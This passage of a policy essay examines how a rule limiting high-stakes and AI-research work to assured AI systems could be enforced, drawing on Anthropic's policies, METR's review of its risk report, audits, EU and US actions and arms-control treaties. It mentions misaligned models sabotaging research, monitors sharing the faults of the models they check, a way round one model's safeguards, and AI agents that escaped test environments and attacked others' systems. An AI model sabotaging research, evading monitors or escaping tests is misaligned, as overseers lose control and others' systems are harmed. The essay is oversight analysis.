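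A model used only inside the company that developed it can still sabotage research or escape from a test, though it can't help an outside criminal unless someone steals it or gains access to it. A developer that withheld releases might use its models more in its own research, because it could give its researchers the computing power that customers would have used.

The public may learn about an internal model late. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has already analysed. Researchers may start using the model before that decision, so they could have used it for more than a month by the time the analysis appears. Judging by the race models discussed earlier, such lags can make restraint harder to sustain.

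For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at improving future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

How much time a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would lose the company a little over two days. A 90-day wait would lose it 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would rise to seven and 45 days, and the company would be more tempted to cheat.

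This rule gives people time to study a new model before it influences the next one, but it is not a safety carve-out. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which nobody has assured either. Anthropic also decides for itself which projects count as safety work, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could easily make it more capable too. The company plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

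Anthropic's policy doesn't reserve any of its research for assurable systems. Heavy use of frontier models elsewhere suggests that its main competitors don't either.

### How much assurance exists now

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the use of models inside the company. It raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These labels are judgements, whereas regulators set numerical limits for aircraft software.

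In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk in July was probably low. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

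The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, which makes its criticism more credible. Outside reviews like this are a step towards assurance, though this one fell well short of providing it.

An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm gets weaker as the model improves. The same improvements make the model more valuable to researchers, so developers will be most tempted to rely on it just as this argument for its safety stops holding. Testing has already become less informative. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the company's models could automate research, because most of the tests had become too easy for them.

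A developer would more easily accept a narrower restriction. Researchers could use frontier models for most of their coding and experiments, while people or assured systems controlled the steps where sabotage would do lasting damage. Those steps might include approving changes to training data, setting the rewards used in training and grading a new model's safety tests. If they were a small share of the work, the developer would keep most of the speed it gets from AI.

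Anthropic's current plans would provide some of the necessary records. The company intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training that departs from its published principles. But frontier models would probably do much of that searching, and if they shared the faults of the models they were checking, they could miss the same sabotage. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs similarly failed on the same inputs.

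## What would it take to enforce a carve-out?

An enforcer can look for an unassured AI system when a developer trains it, someone stores a copy, a customer gets access, or someone relies on it for a decision. A safety carve-out governs the last step, use, which leaves the least evidence.

### Training, possession, access and use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months, in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. The finished model is only a file, and if each parameter (a number learned in training) takes up one byte, a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive.

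Most customers never have that file. They send requests to the supplier's computers, so the supplier can record the requests and cut off a customer's access. But a supplier who sees a question about spare generating capacity can't easily tell whether it came from a student or a control room, or what the person did with the answer.

| What the enforcer looks for | Main evidence | What stays unknown |
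|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips, electricity use, buildings, staff | Who will use the finished model, and for what |
| Possession | Copies of the model file | Whether anyone runs it |
| Access | The supplier's accounts and request logs | Whether an answer affected a decision |
| Use | Records of decisions and the inputs to them | Advice that nobody wrote down |

Controls on access are much weaker when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can get round its safeguards, for example by training it further. The developer also receives no record of what users ask the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

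Even under a perfectly enforced ban on hosted frontier models, a defector could still use the best downloadable model. If that model is better than the assured system, controlling access reduces the benefit of defecting but doesn't eliminate it.

A carve-out avoids the need to define a frontier model, which has troubled other AI rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding. A carve-out can instead list the systems it permits, which excludes uncertified models however they were trained.

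Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules on use can burden AI development as heavily as rules on models, because compliance costs discourage customers. They would rather regulate large AI developers as companies. That would suit a carve-out for AI research, where the developer is also the user, but a regulator wouldn't learn from it what happens inside a power company.

### A rule for grid dispatch

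Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power station should produce. Suppose a law requires dispatch decisions to come from certified software, and a grid operator makes one every five minutes, or 105,120 a year.

The certified program could attach a digital signature to every instruction, using a secret key stored in tamper-resistant hardware. Power stations would reject any instruction without a valid signature. A log would record the software version, all the inputs, the output and any manual changes.

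Inspectors could then feed the logged inputs into their own copy of the program and compare the results. If someone had altered 1% of the decisions, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If someone had altered only ten in the whole year, the chance would be about 3%. If the program always gives the same output for the same input and takes ten seconds per decision, one computer could repeat the entire year in about 12 days, so inspectors wouldn't have to sample.

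Staff and purchase records would fill some of the gaps. Shift rosters show who could have changed an input, written reasons explain manual changes, and invoices show subscriptions to AI services. Inspectors could also interview engineers in private and protect those who report violations.

None of this would reliably reveal outside advice. Suppose an engineer expects a hot afternoon and asks a frontier model on her phone how much demand to plan for. The answer is 10,400 megawatts, and she enters that instead of the official forecast of 10,000. The certified program calculates a correct schedule for that figure, the signature is valid, and the inspectors' copy produces the same schedule. Banning phones in the control room would help, but she could ask before her shift, and the surveys of office workers described earlier suggest that many people ignore bans on AI tools.

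The operator could limit the harm from such advice without knowing its source. For example, the program might reject any manual forecast that differs from the certified one by more than 3% unless a second engineer approves it. On a 10,000-megawatt system, an unapproved change could then shift the forecast by at most 300 megawatts, which an operator with 500 megawatts of spare capacity could normally absorb. But the limit would also block good advice when the certified forecast was badly wrong, and the second engineer might have asked the same model.

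This approach works for dispatch because the decision depends on a few numbers with known safe ranges, but a commander's choice of target has no equivalent range.

### Six tools for enforcement

The available tools differ in how likely they are to detect defection and how severely they punish it, and each applies to only some of the actors a carve-out would cover.

| Tool | What it can detect | Penalty | Whom it reaches |
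|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before sale | Faults in a product or in the evidence for it | No sale | Makers that need a regulated market |
| Procurement terms | Failure to meet the standard in the contract | Loss of the contract | Suppliers, but not the buyer |
| Duties on model suppliers | Accounts and requests that suggest a forbidden use | Fines for the supplier, loss of access for the user | Users of hosted models |
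| Liability and insurance | Little before an accident | Damages, higher premiums or loss of cover | Firms whose assets a court can seize |
| Audits | Differences between records and practice | A bad report, and any sanction that a law or contract attaches to it | Organisations that have to admit auditors |
| Controls on chips and data centres | Large undeclared training runs or deployments | Loss of computing power | Developers and very large users |

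Certification has the best record, as aviation shows, because it applies before anyone can be hurt and doesn't require the regulator to catch violations. But it covers only products that are sold. A bank that builds its own trading system doesn't sell it, so a regulator would also have to require approval before use.

Procurement terms depend on what the buyer wants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence. The American government has instead used its buying power to seek fewer limits on its own use of AI. Besides the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, it proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over every AI tool it buys, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

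Suppliers of hosted models could look for signs of forbidden use, and some already keep the necessary records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect attempts to get round the model's safeguards. An investigator could search those records for a grid operator's requests. However, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time in June 2026, and it is harder to establish whether someone is sitting in a control room.

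Liability applies only after an accident, and only if the victims can show what caused it. A company also can't pay more than it owns. For nuclear power, American law addresses this limit by requiring operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Since each operator may have to pay for another's accident, it has some reason to care how its competitors behave. AI insurance is less settled, and some insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that knows it would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the system before covering it.

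None of this puts much pressure on armed forces, because governments are largely immune from lawsuits over decisions in war.

### What an audit can buy

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Estimated cost | Duration | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000–600,000 | A few weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
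| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | At least several months | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems the auditors didn't sample |
| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they examine internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. At level 3, they would have full access to every model, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. Level 4 would add surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering.

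Money is not the main obstacle. Even $5 million is only about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Fewer than 100 organisations balance supply and demand on the American grid, so auditing each one for $1 million a year would cost less than $100 million annually, well under a dollar per American. These audits would examine users of AI rather than developers, so the actual cost could be quite different.

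Enforcement is difficult because the feasible audits assume a fairly honest company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 audits at least very difficult and level 4 audits infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. Level 2 audits can detect negligence, which probably includes most unapproved use by staff. They are much less likely to expose an organisation that deliberately violates the carve-out and prepares its records to hide it.

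An accurate audit can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pass an audit of their most visible product while nobody examines a riskier internal tool. In the dispatch example, auditors might approve the certified program without seeing the spreadsheet that supplies its forecasts. Findings can also become outdated within days if the company changes a filter or connects a new tool, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

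### The European Union's powers over models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on suppliers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the steps. The Commission can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the supplier to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

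The maximum fine is 3% of the supplier's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because it is based on the previous year's turnover, the fine may be small for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, less than 1% of what it took in during the first half of 2026. Losing the European market would cost far more. The same maximum applies to withholding information or refusing access, so a supplier can't lower its possible fine by refusing to cooperate.

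The European Commission has started cautiously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions with suppliers as its first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Christoph warned in May that the unit overseeing the most advanced models was small, and cited a recommendation to expand such supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030.

The first test involves AI agents that escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

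A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the Act's rules while a company was testing a model, unless the model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the Act would do little to enforce a carve-out for AI research inside a company.

Legal powers over AI models also don't let regulators see how a power company uses one. The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses come closer to doing that, but they don't apply until December 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they won't cover every AI system in sectors such as critical infrastructure.

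### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

The United States has shown how quickly a government can act against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, it switched off both models for everyone.

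Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, 19 days after the order.

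The order controlled access very tightly, but it would have been a poor way to enforce a carve-out. It stopped people from using Fable 5 for recipes as well as for hacking. When the government relaxed it, the partners who regained Mythos 5 included organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So the strongest model went first to some of the organisations a carve-out would restrict. They may have had good reason to want it, since finding flaws in a power company's defences is different from running its grid, but a control on access can't allow one use and block the other.

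*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible, but Lutnick may have lifted the order because it had worked. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity.

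The Commerce Department's power to restrict foreign access to a hosted model might not survive a court case. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export controls regulate things that cross borders, but a hosted model stays in the United States and only its services go abroad. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. By the end of June, one of Anthropic's customers had sued to overturn the order.

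### Chemical and biological weapons

States have tried to ban whole classes of weapons both with and without inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their stocks and factories and open them to international inspectors. Inspectors watched as members destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses.

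A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so a suspect with only a few allies can't block it. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would be embarrassed.

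The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

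The two treaties differ in more than inspections. By the 1990s, most armed forces saw little use for chemical weapons, so they had less reason to cheat. Inspections also don't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. The investigators could at least gather evidence and name those responsible, whereas nobody had a right to enter Sverdlovsk.

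A carve-out for AI would be more like the biological case. A fermenter can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, which is one reason the United States gave for rejecting a draft inspection system in 2001. It thought inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. An operator can switch a computer from one use to another in seconds, without leaving any residue for inspectors to test.

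### Can anyone verify an agreement about AI?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer one of the most detailed plans for doing so. An inspectorate would have to confirm that each country's declared AI work was what the country said it was, and that the country had no large undeclared data centres. The plan combines six sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips run
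- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence services.

Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run on a secure computer and check whether they get the same result. They would then compare how much computing the declared work should have needed with how much the sensors measured. A large discrepancy would suggest a hidden project.

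The measures that rely on people could begin fairly soon. Those that rely on hardware need substantial research, and until that is done a determined state could probably evade them. Baker and colleagues consulted 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but most of the equipment either doesn't exist or hasn't been tested against a serious opponent.

The plan deals mainly with the use of thousands of chips for several months. That covers training frontier models and releasing them to millions of users, but not necessarily running one copy of a model to advise an air force. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its power meters are accurate to 1%, about 1,000 chips could be doing something undeclared without the meters detecting it. If one copy of a large model needs 16 chips, those 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies.

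The small share of work that is high-stakes makes this worse. Organisations can accept a carve-out partly because it covers perhaps a thousandth of their computing, but that is smaller than the measurement error in this example. Combining the six methods helps much less when each is weak. If each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 98% of the time, compared with only 26% if each had a 5% chance.

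The chip features and data taps might do better. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model could be encrypted so that only monitored chips can run it, which could let inspectors know about every use, however small. This would require every copy to stay under control from the start, so it wouldn't work for a stolen or published model. Inspectors might also see what a general asked without learning whether he followed the advice.

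*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a similar focus. Its three goals are to locate computing power, confirm that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and check that models' test results are authentic. Achieving all three would not show which system had aimed a missile.

Rival states could therefore verify a limit on training more easily than a carve-out. Such a limit could also support a carve-out indirectly. If neither side can train a much stronger model, the frontier system's advantage over the assured one stops growing, and so does the reward for secretly using the frontier system.

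### Military exemptions and emergency waivers

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exemption this broad makes a law easier to pass, but it excludes the actors under the most competitive pressure and some of the most dangerous uses.

A narrower exemption would depend on what a system does rather than who owns it. Legislators might exempt cyber operations from the carve-out, because a weaker model is a serious handicap there, but keep nuclear warning systems in it, because a faster warning helps little if it may be false. Military payroll and power supply need no exemption. The armed forces would still have to show an independent body with security clearance which category each system belonged to.

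Emergency waivers need similar care. Suppose a storm disables a grid operator's certified dispatch program. A sensible rule would first require the operator to use an earlier certified version or manual control, which staff should practise. If neither worked, the operator could use a frontier model for 48 hours after notifying the regulator, but would have to keep a complete log and submit to an outside review. Any extension would need the regulator's consent.

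The total time under waiver is a better warning sign than the number of waivers. An operator that used two 48-hour waivers in a year would have spent about 1% of it outside the carve-out, while an operator with a single open-ended waiver might be outside it permanently, as happened with the W88 warhead's explosive. But that 1% could contain a large share of the year's danger if those waivers cover storms, when a dispatch mistake is most likely to cause a blackout.

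For states, the equivalent is a withdrawal clause. Both weapons conventions let a member leave with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its interests. The delay gives other members time to respond. With AI, the delay would help only if the departing state couldn't prepare in advance. An air force that kept a tested frontier model in storage could install it the day the notice expired, or earlier if nobody was checking for violations.

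### Abuse and unequal burdens

The powers needed to enforce a carve-out could also be used to punish a company or favour its rivals. The June order against Anthropic illustrates the danger, whatever its motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. It was also unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply chain risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to.

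Four months later, the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing new models. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered. A company can't comply with a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a clear, fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council also wants Congress to legislate, because a later president can easily undo an executive order. For a carve-out, such a law could require written reasons, a right of appeal and the same test for every supplier. The government would sometimes have to rely on secret evidence, but a court could examine it.

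Monitoring carries its own risks. An inspectorate with access to every data centre would hold valuable trade secrets, and whoever controlled a switch for disabling forbidden computing could also use it against political opponents. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But limiting inspections this way conflicts with enforcing a carve-out, since high-stakes use may need very few chips. Preventing an engineer from consulting a model at home would require surveillance that most democracies would, and probably should, reject.

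Enforcement can also put honest participants at a disadvantage. A $1 million audit is trivial for a frontier developer, but it would take 5% of the revenue of a small utility that earns $20 million a year. Governments could pay for such audits, or let small operators share certified software.

The imbalance is more serious between states. Journalists, courts and employees who can safely speak out make violations easier to discover in an open country than in one that imprisons whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues add that a country which complies alone may weaken its own AI industry and still suffer from a rival's accident.

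A treaty could reduce this problem by taking effect in stages. Each side would accept a restriction only after inspectors had shown they could verify compliance in the other country. The first stage might cover training runs in known data centres. Nuclear warning systems would follow if the two sides found a way to inspect them without revealing how they work. Cyber operations would come last, if at all, because compliance there is hardest to confirm.
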